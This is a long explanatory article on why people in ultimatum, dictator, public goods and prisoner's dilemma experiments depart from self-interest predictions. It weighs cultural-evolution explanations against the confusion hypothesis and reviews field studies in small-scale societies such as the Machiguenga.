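# Cultural evolution and why people depart from game-theoretic incentives

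## The games, the self-interest prediction and the cultural explanation

Cultural evolution is change over time in how common different learned behaviours are. It depends on who copies whom and on which behaviours persist once people have learned them. Researchers have applied the idea to languages, technologies and moral opinions, and some have also applied it to a puzzle from experimental economics. When people play simple games for real money, many share, cooperate and punish in ways that reduce their own earnings. The cultural explanation is that players bring to the laboratory rules of conduct they learned from the people around them, and that such rules can persist in a society even though they cost their followers money.

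The benchmark for "poorer than they needed to be" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Experimenters use it to work out what players would do if each maximised their own money and expected the others to do the same. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, call the assumption behind this self-interest prediction the "selfishness axiom". A player can break either part of it. For example, someone who offers a stranger half the money, for fear that the stranger will turn down less, is still trying to get as much money as possible but does not expect the stranger to do the same.

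Most of the evidence comes from one-shot anonymous games. People play these games once, with partners whose identity they never learn, so reputation and future reciprocity should not matter.

### The ultimatum game

Two players have 20 dollars to divide in 1-dollar units. One, the proposer, offers some of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares. If not, both get nothing. The game then ends.

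To find the self-interest prediction, start from the last move and work back, a method called backward induction. A responder who faces an offer of 1 dollar can have 1 dollar or nothing, and takes the dollar. The same goes for every larger offer. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 dollar and keeps 19. (At an offer of zero the responder has no reason to prefer either answer, so a proposer who offers nothing is gambling.)

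Other ways to play are also stable. Suppose the proposer knows that the responder would refuse anything under 10 dollars. The proposer then does best to offer 10, and the responder loses nothing by the threat because no lower offer is made. Neither can gain by changing only their own plan, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The same holds for a threshold of 3 dollars, or 15. Backward induction rules out all but the equilibrium with the lowest offer, because a responder actually offered 1 dollar would not carry out the threat.

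Real responders do reject low offers. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and experimenters had published thousands more by the time Güth and Kocher (2013) surveyed the field. Henrich and colleagues report that in student samples the most common offer is almost always 50%, the average offer is 40 to 45%, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. With 20 dollars to split, the average offer is therefore 8 or 9 dollars, and responders turn down 4 dollars about half the time.

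Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, combined several meta-analyses. The mean offer was 41.5% of the stake. Fewer than 4% of offers were a tenth of the stake or less, and responders rejected 16% of all offers. The smallest offer responders would accept averaged 27.1%, more than 14 points below the mean offer. In an equilibrium the offer equals the responder's minimum, so players do not follow the even-split equilibrium or any other.

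High offers are weaker evidence against selfishness than they look. If a proposer dividing 20 dollars offers 4, responders accept about half the time, so the proposer earns 8 on average. An offer of 10 is almost never refused and leaves the proposer with 10. A selfish proposer with accurate beliefs about responders would therefore offer something near half. Rejections are stronger evidence, because a responder who turns down 4 dollars from a stranger they will never meet again gets nothing for it.

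The evidence is mixed on whether people reject 4 dollars only because the sum is small. Henrich and colleagues report that stakes as high as three months' income did not substantially change the results, and that some American responders turned down 80 dollars out of 400. But in an experiment in India, published in 2011, rejections approached zero as stakes rose to 40 weeks' wages, although the instructions told proposers that a responder who wanted money should accept any positive offer.

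### The dictator game

The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the veto. One player divides the 20 dollars and the other gets whatever is left. The self-interest prediction is a gift of zero, whatever the first player believes about the second.

The most common gift among students is zero. But the average is usually 20 to 30%, or 4 to 6 dollars, and 64% of dictators gave something in the studies pooled in *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011). Ultimatum offers are higher, at 8 or 9 dollars, which suggests that fear of rejection accounts for a good part of what proposers give, perhaps half, and that something else accounts for the rest.

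That remainder depends on how the experimenter sets up the choice. In some versions the dictator may take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel found no significant effect of this option. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the data in 2014, questioned how Engel had coded the option, and found that it significantly reduced giving. If they are right, the effect is hard to reconcile with the view that dictators simply care a fixed amount about the recipient's income, because a dictator who was happy to give 5 dollars can still do so. It is easier to explain if players infer from the options what would count as decent.

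### The public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma

The public goods game sets private gain against group gain. Four players each receive 20 dollars and decide, at the same time and in private, how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally, whoever paid in, so every dollar given returns 50 cents to each of the four. If a player gives g and the whole group gives G, that player ends with

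20 − g + 0.5 × G.

A dollar in the fund is worth 2 dollars to the group and 50 cents to the person who gave it. If all four give everything, each ends with 40 dollars. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the three end with 30 each and the free-rider has 50. Whatever the others do, a player ends up 50 cents better off for each dollar kept, so the self-interest prediction is that everyone gives nothing.

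Students who play once give 40 to 60% on average, though most give either everything or nothing. They contribute more when the experimenter multiplies the fund by more, which lowers the net cost of giving. When the same people play together repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero. Players may be slowly learning that they earn more by giving less, or the givers may be losing patience with the free-riders.

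The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict with two players and two choices. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, used payoffs like these, in a laboratory currency that they later exchanged for cash:

| A player's own earnings | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 500 | 90 |
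| Player defects | 600 | 200 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 600 instead of 500. Against a defector, it earns 200 instead of 90. Defecting pays more in both cases, so two money-maximisers defect and get 200 each, when they could have had 500 each by cooperating.

Gächter and colleagues had 162 students at the University of Nottingham play eight such games online, with the choices labelled A and B and the results withheld until the end. Before each choice, the students had to answer eight questions correctly about who would earn what. Depending on the payoffs, 28% to 49% cooperated, with the highest rate in the game shown in the table. A quarter of the students defected in all eight games and 8% cooperated in all eight. The other two thirds switched between cooperating and defecting, which someone maximising their own money would have no reason to do. Because playing eight games in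 a row might teach people to react to the numbers, they also recruited 1,609 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play one game each. Cooperation rates there ranged from 47% to 64%. In both designs, cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. People seem to consider how much the pair can gain together, even though a larger joint gain gives neither player a selfish reason to cooperate.

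When both groups played all eight games, the workers cooperated in 3.9 games on average and the students in 3.0. Students may be a poor guide to how everyone else behaves, and in this case they were more selfish than the workers.

### Preferences close the gap without explaining it

These results do not refute game theory, which does not require players to be selfish. A payoff in the theory is a utility, a number for how much a player wants an outcome. Jansson (2026) points out in *Modelling cultural evolution* that what a player wants may include other people's well-being, and that the claim that people maximise utility then comes close to a tautology. The experiments show a gap between behaviour and monetary incentives, which a theorist can always close by adding a preference to the player's utility.

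A simplified version of a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt shows how. Suppose a responder dislikes being behind, and that each dollar by which the proposer ends up ahead spoils the deal by 50 cents' worth. An offer of x dollars out of 20 leaves the proposer 20 − 2x ahead, so accepting it is worth

x − 0.5 × (20 − 2x) = 2x − 10.

Rejecting is worth zero to the responder because it leaves both players with nothing. This responder turns down 4 dollars, is indifferent at 5 and accepts 6. The 5-dollar threshold, which the model produces with a single parameter, is close to the pooled threshold of 27%, or 5.42 dollars out of 20.

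Henrich and colleagues credit models of this kind with remarkable success in accounting for how students play. Some details fit less well. In a large collection of classroom ultimatum games, most of them without money at stake, responders accepted an exactly even split markedly more often than one just short of it. A smooth dislike of being behind would lead responders to treat 49% and 50% almost alike, whereas a rule of splitting evenly would lead them to treat the two differently. A larger difficulty is that the strength of the dislike is an input. The model doesn't explain why it is worth 50 cents on the dollar and not zero, or whether it would be the same in a person who had grown up somewhere else. People could have inherited the preference, worked it out from their own experience, or acquired it from others.

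### Norms and copying

The cultural explanation rests on that last possibility, and it needs a few terms.

A norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group learn from one another and expect one another to follow, such as queueing at a bakery. A person who has internalised a norm follows it because they want to, even when nobody can see or punish them, like a walker who carries their litter home from an empty beach.

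Norms can change the game that people are in. Jansson's everyday example of a prisoner's dilemma is two flatmates who would each rather the other took out the rubbish. Suppose a flatmate gets 3 for shirking while the other does the work, 2 if both do their share, 1 if neither does and 0 for doing it alone. Shirking then gives the higher payoff whatever the other does. But if the flat has a norm, and shirking on someone who does their share brings disapproval that lowers that payoff from 3 to 1.5, it is better to do one's share when the other does. It is still better to shirk when the other shirks. The flat now has two stable patterns, one where both do their share and one where both shirk, and the process that settles it on one of them is called equilibrium selection.

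In a one-shot anonymous game, players face no disapproval for breaking a norm. If norms still explain how people play, players must have internalised those norms, or at least follow them out of habit.

Researchers can measure norms separately from behaviour. In a method devised by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, people rate how socially appropriate each possible action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. This gives them a reason to report what others think instead of their private opinion. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf* (2026) summarises results showing that the norm for a dictator is an even split, though this norm is weaker when the dictator had to work for the money. In the ultimatum game, the norm is for proposers to make fair offers and for responders to reject unfair ones, even at a cost to themselves.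 Yet dictators give only 20 to 30% on average, and the most common gift is nothing. Norms are therefore at most one of the influences on what people do, and a cultural explanation has to cover how strongly they affect behaviour as well as what they prescribe.

Cultural evolution is the change in such behaviours over time. If hugs replace handshakes in a town because newcomers and teenagers copy their friends, the town's greetings have evolved culturally, with no change in anyone's genes. The long-run result depends on how people choose whom to copy, and two patterns of copying matter most here.

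Conformist transmission means copying the majority behaviour at a rate higher than its share of the population. Jansson's example is a tourist who picks a restaurant by looking at how full it is. Each restaurant's pull is its number of guests plus one, raised to a power α, and the tourist's chance of choosing it is proportional to that pull. With 6 guests in one restaurant and 2 in another, the pulls are 7 and 3 when α is 1, so the tourist picks the fuller one 70% of the time, which amounts to copying someone at random. When α is 2, the pulls are 49 and 9, and the tourist picks the fuller one 84% of the time. Jansson simulated an evening with five restaurants in which nobody knew anything about the food. Under random copying the crowds were uneven, but the fullest restaurant kept changing. With a conformity bias, one restaurant came to dominate.

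Payoff-biased copying means copying the behaviour of people who earn more, as when a farmer plants the variety that brought a neighbour the best harvest. Modellers often write the chance that one person adopts another's behaviour as

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other person earns and β is how strongly earnings guide imitation. Schank and Miller discuss this formula and its limits. If β is close to zero, people copy by the toss of a coin. If β times d is 2, they copy the higher earner 88% of the time.

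These two patterns can lead to opposite behavior. In the public goods game above, the free-rider earned 50 dollars and the givers earned 30 each, so people who copy high earners will copy the free-rider. People who copy the majority will copy the givers, as long as most players give. A costly norm can last only if something counteracts the copying of high earners.

### Four claims, and the rivals

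For the cultural explanation to be right, four things have to be true.

1. *People knowingly depart from the self-interest prediction.* They understand which choice earns them the most and make a different one. If they have misread the game, there is no norm to explain.

2. *The departure differs between groups in ways that individual traits do not explain.* Evidence from students cannot settle this. Student populations around the world play much alike, which might reflect a universal human motive or might reflect how similar students' lives are. Age, sex and similar traits predict little in these games. Henrich and colleagues took the games to 15 small-scale societies because of this gap in the evidence.

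3. *People learn the behaviour from others.* Differences between groups are not enough, since each person might work out alone what pays in local conditions. Nor is it enough that children play more selfishly than adults and grow fairer until about 22, as Henrich and colleagues note, because maturing could have the same effect. Genes play some part: Schank and Miller cite research that attributes 42% of the variation in responders' behaviour to them. A figure of that kind concerns differences among the people studied, and it leaves open why one society differs from another.

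4. *Some learning process can keep a costly behaviour common.* Payoff-biased copying on its own looks likely to wear such a behaviour away. Whether conformity, punishment or competition between groups can hold it in place is partly a mathematical question, and a model can show that a process would be sufficient without showing that it is the one at work.

The cultural explanation has three main rivals. According to the confusion hypothesis, much apparent generosity comes from players who have not understood which choices earn them the most. According to the ecological account, people adjust individually to the local ways of making a living, and neighbours behave alike because they face the same conditions. According to the mismatch hypothesis, generosity towards strangers comes from instincts that evolved for repeated dealings and that people misapply in the laboratory. The confusion hypothesis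 is the most damaging of the three if it is true, because the other two, like the cultural explanation, start from the premise that the generosity is real.

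## Laboratory tests of whether players understand the game

Most of the support for the confusion hypothesis comes from the public goods game, especially when people play it repeatedly. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, the biologists Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 repeated games from 129 studies, with 17,940 players. On average, players contributed 49% of their money in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

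One reading is that many players are conditional cooperators, who give if others give and stop if others stop. For example, in a group of four players with 20 tokens each, three might give whatever the rest of their group averaged in the previous round, while the fourth never gives. If the three open with 10 tokens, each sees two people giving 10 and one giving nothing, so each gives the average, 6.7, in the next round. After that they give 4.4, and then 3. Cooperation collapses even though everyone understands the game and nobody's attitude changes.

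The competing explanation is that players start out unsure which choice earns the most, contribute a middling amount, and move towards zero as they notice that giving less earns them more. The 49% would then reflect their uncertainty, and there would be no generosity for a norm to explain. Both explanations predict that contributions will fall, so the decline alone is not enough to tell which is right.

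### Asking players for a plan

In ordinary play, someone who gives 3 tokens may be selfish, or may be fair-minded and expect others to give little. To avoid this ambiguity, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, used the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

Forty-four students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. A token in the common fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member. The students answered all ten control questions about the payoffs correctly, and each chose a single amount to contribute. Then each filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much they would give for each average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three. A die roll picked one member of each group, whose contribution came from the table, while the other three gave the single amounts they had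 chosen. Any row could therefore cost a student real money.

The player whose table is used is responding to choices the others have already made. In every row, the player loses 0.6 of a token for each token they contribute, so a player who wants only money enters zero in all 21 rows, whatever they believe about the rest of the group.

Thirteen students (30%) wrote zero for all 21 entries. Twenty-two (50%) were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with what the others gave. Four of these matched the others exactly, but most tended to give less, and only 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they were responding to. Six more students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggested that contributions decline because some people never give and conditional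 cooperators give a little less than they see others give.

Other laboratories have replicated the result many times, and conditional cooperators usually make up half of the players or more. But the method assumes that players understand the game. A student can calculate the payoffs in ten worked examples without noticing that contributing nothing always earns the most, and a table that lists other people's contributions in increasing order can itself encourage players to enter increasing contributions of their own.

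### Partners that cannot benefit

If people give because they care about their groupmates, they should stop when the groupmates are computer programs that earn nothing. In *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) grouped single players with programs, and the players knew it. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion* (2011), a comment on the experiment, reports that players put an average of 28.6% of their money into the shared fund when their partners were programs and 52.8% when their partners were people. Houser and Kurzban divided the first figure by the second and attributed 54% of all giving to confusion.

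Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West combined this idea with the strategy method in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016). Players facing computers divided into the same types as players facing people. About half were conditional cooperators, and these were more likely than the free-riders to misunderstand the game, as Katuščák and Miklánek (2023) note in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. Burton-Chellew's interpretation, in Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, is that many so-called conditional cooperators think generosity will make them money. That belief would be sensible in many everyday projects, which fail unless enough people join in, but it is false in this game.

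The first experiments to combine computers with the strategy method had only 40 and 72 participants and compared separate groups of people. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a larger experiment in Lausanne, where 845 participants filled in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for programs that chose at random. Participants had to click a button confirming that they were in a group with the computer only.

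| Behaviour in the table | With people | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants matched people's contributions and gave nothing to programs, as a conditional cooperator who understood the game should. Laziness does not explain the others' choices. When the experimenters gave 64 participants tables already filled with zeros, so that giving nothing took no effort, 70% still changed the entries to give something to the programs.

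The result seems to count strongly against the cultural explanation, but only if we assume that nobody but a confused person would give to a program. Someone who has internalised a norm of doing their share might follow it out of habit, even where it makes no sense. The Lausanne paper raises this possibility and replies that such habits could misfire just as easily in one-shot games between strangers, so experimenters still could not infer what people care about from their choices. This is a fair objection to treating the games as a measure of concern for others. It is a weaker objection to the view that players learned their behaviour, since people can learn habits too. But giving out of habit would be hard to reconcile with the claim that people *knowingly* give up money.

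### Showing earnings or showing choices

Camille's partner being a program is an odd situation, and critics can always say that it changes the game.

Suppose instead that a player, Camille, is in a group with three real people. She understands the payoffs and learns after each round what the other three gave, so she can work out her own earnings. If the experimenter also displays her earnings, she learns nothing new and should play as before.

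Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) based an experiment on this reasoning in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. They had 616 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, players in some groups saw only their own earnings, in others only their groupmates' contributions, in others both, and in the rest neither.

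Groups that saw only their earnings cut their contributions from 49% to 18%, or 3.6 points a round. Groups that saw only their groupmates' choices cut theirs from 47% to 29%, or 1.9 points a round. Contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster in groups that saw both choices and earnings than in groups that saw only choices, although anyone who understood the game could have worked out the earnings from the choices.

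A second part of the experiment makes it less likely that the earnings display worked only by reminding well-informed players what generosity costs. Everyone played one round with programs before the nine rounds and another afterwards. In the first, 82% gave the programs something, and the average gift was 41%. In the second, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the group, and it had dropped most among people who had seen their earnings. Disappointment with human groupmates would not explain why people gave less to programs.

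The paper's other conclusion, that seeing groupmates' choices has a negligible effect, has weaker support. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw choices than in groups that saw nothing. This difference was not statistically significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval includes an effect of about 2.2 points a round. That is larger than the 1.7-point gap between the groups that saw only earnings and those that saw only choices, so conditional cooperation could still account for a sizeable part of the decline.

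Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked people to pick a description of their motives when playing with humans. Making as much money as possible for themselves was chosen by 54%, while 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, 12% chose helping the group at their own expense, and 6% chose earning more than others. They answered after nine rounds of falling contributions, so some may have been describing how they ended up playing rather than how they began.

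### The black box

The black box design hides the social side of the game from players. Experimenters ask them how many virtual coins they want to put into a virtual box that will pay back an uncertain amount. The players are in fact in a public goods game, and the payout depends partly on other people's coins. Because players don't know this, they can't be acting out of generosity, fairness or disappointment in others. They also have no apparent partners to trigger a habit of cooperating, so the design avoids the objection to experiments in which people play with computer programs.

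*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes the original experiment, in which players put in 40 to 50% of their coins at first and about 15% by the sixteenth and last round. Contributions fell in almost the same way among players who knew they were in a public goods game. In both versions, about 4% of players still put in everything at the end.

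The match could be a coincidence. People with no information may well start near the middle simply because it is the middle, and people who understand the game may start there for reasons of their own. So Burton-Chellew and West looked for something that learning predicts in more detail. It is hard to learn from earnings that depend mostly on other people. If r is the return to each player from one token and n is the size of the group, the share of a player's possible range of earnings that the player controls is

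(1 − r) / ((1 − r) + r × (n − 1)).

The numerator is the most a player can lose by giving, and r × (n − 1) is the most they can gain from the other players' giving. With three players and a return of 0.4, the share is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%. With twelve players and the same return, it drops to 12%. With three players and a return of 0.8, it is 11%, because giving costs so little that the loss is hard to notice.

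Accordingly, black-box players' contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds in the 43% condition, but ended at just over 50% in the other two, with no sign of learning. People can learn even in those conditions if they have enough rounds. When programs supplied the other coins, players in the twelve-member version put in 9.7 of 20 coins at the end of a 16-round game and 5.4 at the end of a 40-round game.

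The 237 published games show the same pattern, with faster declines where players had more control over their own earnings. Generosity could produce something similar, since each token also does more good for others when the return is higher or the group is larger, which gives an altruist a reason to keep contributing. Burton-Chellew and West compared learning with a range of such explanations and concluded that learning best explains the rate of decline.

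Their paper also covers ten games, with 255 players, in which r was greater than 1, so giving everything was best for both the giver and the group. Yet players began by giving only 66%. Spite might explain some of the shortfall, but altruism cannot. Uncertain people probably choose amounts somewhere in the middle. In the ordinary game, the money-maximising choice is zero and nobody can give less, so every mistake looks like generosity.

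### Can better instructions remove the confusion?

If players give because they do not know which strategy earns them the most, telling them should reduce giving. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some players, but not others, which strategy earned the most for the individual and which earned the most for the group. They found no statistically significant difference in giving, either in the strategy-method tables or in repeated play. This is probably the hardest result to reconcile with the confusion hypothesis, because the treatment directly targets the supposed cause.

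A year later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave players more training than usual and required them to answer the quiz questions correctly before continuing. By the researchers' own measure, only 2.5% of players in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game. Players gave more to people than to computers, and the mix of player types differed between the two. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive contributions to people, and suggested that social norms may be the main reason for contributions to computers.

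Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of players in the second study had failed a different question, which Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used in 2016. That question asked whether the amount that earns a player the most money depends on what the others give. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should give, to maximise their own benefit, if the other group members gave 30 units in total. The correct answers are "no" and "zero", and a player who understands the game should get both right.

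A player could get the first question right and the second wrong by learning that zero is the answer to that example but not that it is the answer to every example. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players may instead imagine that their choice can influence the others within the same round. They also cite an experiment by Toke Fosgaard and co-workers in which about 40% of 2,042 participants got a question like Wang's wrong, despite having passed a quiz.

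In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that training had reduced confusion. In their *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

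The question behind the 74% figure is also an imperfect test of understanding. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked their own version, 153 participants (25%) answered correctly, but 75 of them had just given money to computers. Either the question misses other kinds of misunderstanding, or some people who know how to earn the most money give to computers anyway. Self-reports are no better, because people who misunderstand a game do not usually know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task.

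Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, suspected that players were also trying to do what the experimenter seemed to want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. To keep confusion low, they had 259 participants in Prague play in pairs, with pen and paper, a full table of earnings and a quiz that staff checked person by person. Some participants filled in a strategy-method table based on their partner's contribution, while others filled in the same table based on a random number unrelated to the partner. In the second group, 28.6% gave more when the number was higher, although they had no reason to.

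The researchers then let other participants skip the table by naming one fixed contribution or letting chance pick one from a range. When the number they could respond to was meaningless, the share of conditional cooperators fell from 28.6% to 4.6%, about what random answers would produce. When the number was the partner's real contribution, the share fell from 65% to 39.7%.

Katuščák and Miklánek conclude that conditional cooperation is real but that the usual method exaggerates it. An alternative explanation is that naming one number takes less work than filling in eleven tickets. Their other results matter at least as much for the cultural explanation. With a real partner and the ways out available, 36.5% of participants gave nothing, so most were still willing to give something even after all that help with the payoffs. In the ordinary one-off choice, participants across the whole experiment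 gave 47% of their tokens, though each token given cost them only a quarter of its value.

These experiments cast doubt on using the level of contributions in public goods games to measure players' norms. Players who have had only standard instructions give computer programs between half and nine tenths as much as they give people. But some giving remains even after the game is carefully explained, and a decline in contributions over ten rounds may reflect learning, disappointment or both.

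### Simpler games and larger sums

The other games are harder to misunderstand. A responder in the ultimatum game only has to accept or reject an offer, with no multiplier, no simultaneous choice by others and no average to work out. A responder who rejects an offer might misjudge whether the encounter is really anonymous, or really the last, and this possibility is central to the mismatch hypothesis. But the responder seems unlikely to miss that rejecting the offer means getting no money.

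Raising the stakes is a further check, because careless players should take more care over a month's pay than over pocket money. In the Lausanne experiment with earnings and choices, 20 tokens were worth half a Swiss franc. Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that studies have generally found little effect from larger stakes. This suggests that inattention is not the problem in public goods games, but it doesn't show whether players are generous or misunderstand the game, because either would persist at higher stakes.

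In the ultimatum game, smaller increases in the stakes made little difference to how often responders rejected offers, but rejections almost vanished at the highest stakes in the Indian experiment. People who did not understand that rejecting an offer costs them money would have no reason to reject less often as the cost rose. Responders therefore seem to understand the cost, and to be willing to pay it when it is low.

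This also tells against the simplest model of inequality aversion. Let the stake be S dollars and let the responder again lose 50 cents for every dollar by which the proposer is ahead. Accepting x dollars is then worth

x − 0.5 × (S − 2x) = 2x − 0.5 × S,

which is zero when x is a quarter of S. The responder refuses anything below a quarter, whether the stake is 20 dollars or 20,000, so the model predicts that stakes make no difference. A norm against accepting insulting offers, which people follow until it becomes too expensive, fits the Indian result better. So does a dislike of unfairness that grows more slowly than the money.

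Dictator gifts are harder to judge. Dictators have no reason to be confused about the payoffs, because they lose whatever they give and nobody else makes a decision. Experimenter demand is a more serious worry. Someone who receives 20 dollars and an invitation to divide it with a stranger may well guess that the experimenter expects some sharing, much as the Prague students seem to have guessed that they were supposed to fill in a table with rising numbers. If Zhang and Ortmann are right that dictators give less when they may also take, that would be consistent with this explanation. But working out what a situation calls for, and then doing it at one's own expense, is close to following a norm, and the dictator game alone cannot distinguish norm following from experimenter demand.

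Differences in understanding could also be mistaken for differences in culture. If people in one place find the instructions harder than people in another, their public goods contributions will differ even if their norms are identical, so researchers who run the games in other countries have to check each player's comprehension.

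## Games played in small-scale societies

Other things besides players' understanding can differ by accident when an experiment moves from one country to another. When Alvin Roth and three co-workers ran ultimatum games with students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Jerusalem and Ljubljana in 1991, they controlled for stakes, procedures, translations and currency units, so that differences between cities would be hard to blame on the experiment. Most of the differences they found were small. Joseph Henrich's *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (2000) gives average first-round offers of 45% of the stake in Pittsburgh and Tokyo and 36% in Jerusalem. The most common offer in all three cities was half. Responders in Jerusalem turned down 33% of offers, against 22% in Pittsburgh.

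Roth and his co-workers tentatively attributed the differences to culture. Many economists were more impressed by how alike the students were, and built models in which people are born with a taste for fairness or for punishing unfairness. Henrich was the first to run the ultimatum game outside industrialised societies.

### A village in the Peruvian Amazon

The Machiguenga live in the forests of south-eastern Peru, where they grow manioc, hunt, fish and gather. Each family produces nearly all it needs and rarely cooperates with people outside it. When Henrich worked there, people almost never dealt with strangers, except on occasional river trips to towns at least eight hours away.

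Henrich ran the ultimatum game in Camisea, a village with about 70 adults. The stake was 20 soles, or 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local people. He told players only that their partner was someone else in the village. The first twelve players heard the rules in Spanish, then from a Machiguenga schoolteacher in their own language, and then a third time alone. Everyone had to answer two practice questions correctly before playing, and Henrich turned away several people who still could not after half an hour or more.

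The 21 proposers offered 26% of the stake on average, and the most common offer was 15%. Ten offers were below 20%. Responders rejected one of these and accepted every other offer.

This odd result might have come from the large stake, the wording, the village's small size or Henrich himself. So he repeated the experiment in Los Angeles with 15 pairs of graduate students from a single anthropology department, which, like the village, was a community of about 70 adults who knew him. The students played for 160 dollars, or 2.3 days' pay for a student job, with the same instructions and the same kind of practice questions. Their offers averaged 48%, none was below 20%, and nobody refused.

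In interviews afterwards, several Machiguenga responders said they would accept any amount, however much the proposer kept, and seemed to feel that drawing the responder's role was just bad luck. Students in Los Angeles said they would refuse unfair offers, by which they usually meant less than 25%. Some proposers there gave half because they thought it was fair. Others thought most people would accept less, but gave half to be sure of getting their 80 dollars.

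A few Machiguenga proposers did offer half, and called it fair. All of them had more contact with Westerners, particularly missionaries, than their neighbours did. Henrich suggests that they may have picked up Western notions of fairness this way. This is the only hint of learning in the experiment, and it is weak because it concerns only a handful of people, and those who seek out missionaries may have been unusual to begin with.

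The Machiguenga responders played almost exactly as self-interest predicts, but the proposers gave away a quarter of more than two days' pay, even though their neighbours would apparently have accepted nearly any offer.

### Fifteen societies

To find out whether the results from one village were a fluke, twelve experienced field researchers ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, slash-and-burn gardeners, herders and small farmers across 12 countries. All the games were one-shot and anonymous, usually for at least a day's wages, and 564 pairs played the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues published the overall results in 2005. The table covers nine of the groups.

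| Group | Mean ultimatum offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

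(In Lamalera the researcher invented the low offers that responders saw, so their refusals are not comparable with the rest.)

Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the societies. Responders came closer to the self-interest prediction, which described their behavior well in about half of the societies. The Aché refused nothing, but almost every offer they saw was near half, so this is little evidence of self-interest. The Tsimane provide better evidence because they accepted every offer, and nearly half of the offers were 30% or less. The Hadza, who are foragers, refused 9 of the 21 offers that were 20% or lower.

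Many Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half, and responders refused those offers about as often as low ones. Students rarely do either. A responder who only minds being behind, as in the simplified inequality model, would never turn down an offer of 60%. Henrich and colleagues point to gift customs in these villages. Accepting a gift creates a debt, which the giver can call in at an awkward time or in an awkward form, and someone who cannot repay loses standing. People there often refuse large gifts they did not ask for, and the players may have brought that caution into the game, even though accepting an offer there created no debt.

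The researchers found similar parallels elsewhere. When a Lamalera crew brings in a whale, one person carefully divides it into shares fixed in advance. In the game, 63% of Lamalera proposers split the stake evenly. Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find and forgo their own share. Hadza hunters also share meat, but they complain a good deal about it, and some wait until dark to smuggle it home.

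These stories are perhaps more persuasive than they should be, because the researchers came up with most of them after seeing the results. If the Hadza had offered half, their extensive sharing of meat would have explained that as well. The Orma case is better evidence because the players themselves recognised the public goods game as a *harambee*, a collection from households for a road or a school, and named it "the harambee game". They gave 58% on average, and everyone gave something. The Machiguenga gave 22% in a public goods game, while students in Michigan gave 43% under the same rules and with the same experimenters.

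The experiments differed from place to place. To help the Aché understand the game, Kim Hill compared it to how they share the fat of game animals. John Patton invited the Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador to play by calling a *minga*, their word for a gathering to do communal work. Either choice might have made people more generous. But Patton invited both of his groups in the same way, and the Achuar offered 43% while the Quichua offered 25%. The two groups live side by side and often marry each other. Patton also paired players at random across the groups, so both sets of proposers faced the same risk of refusal. This is probably the cleanest comparison in the study, though it is based on only 29 pairs.

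### Were the high offers prudent?

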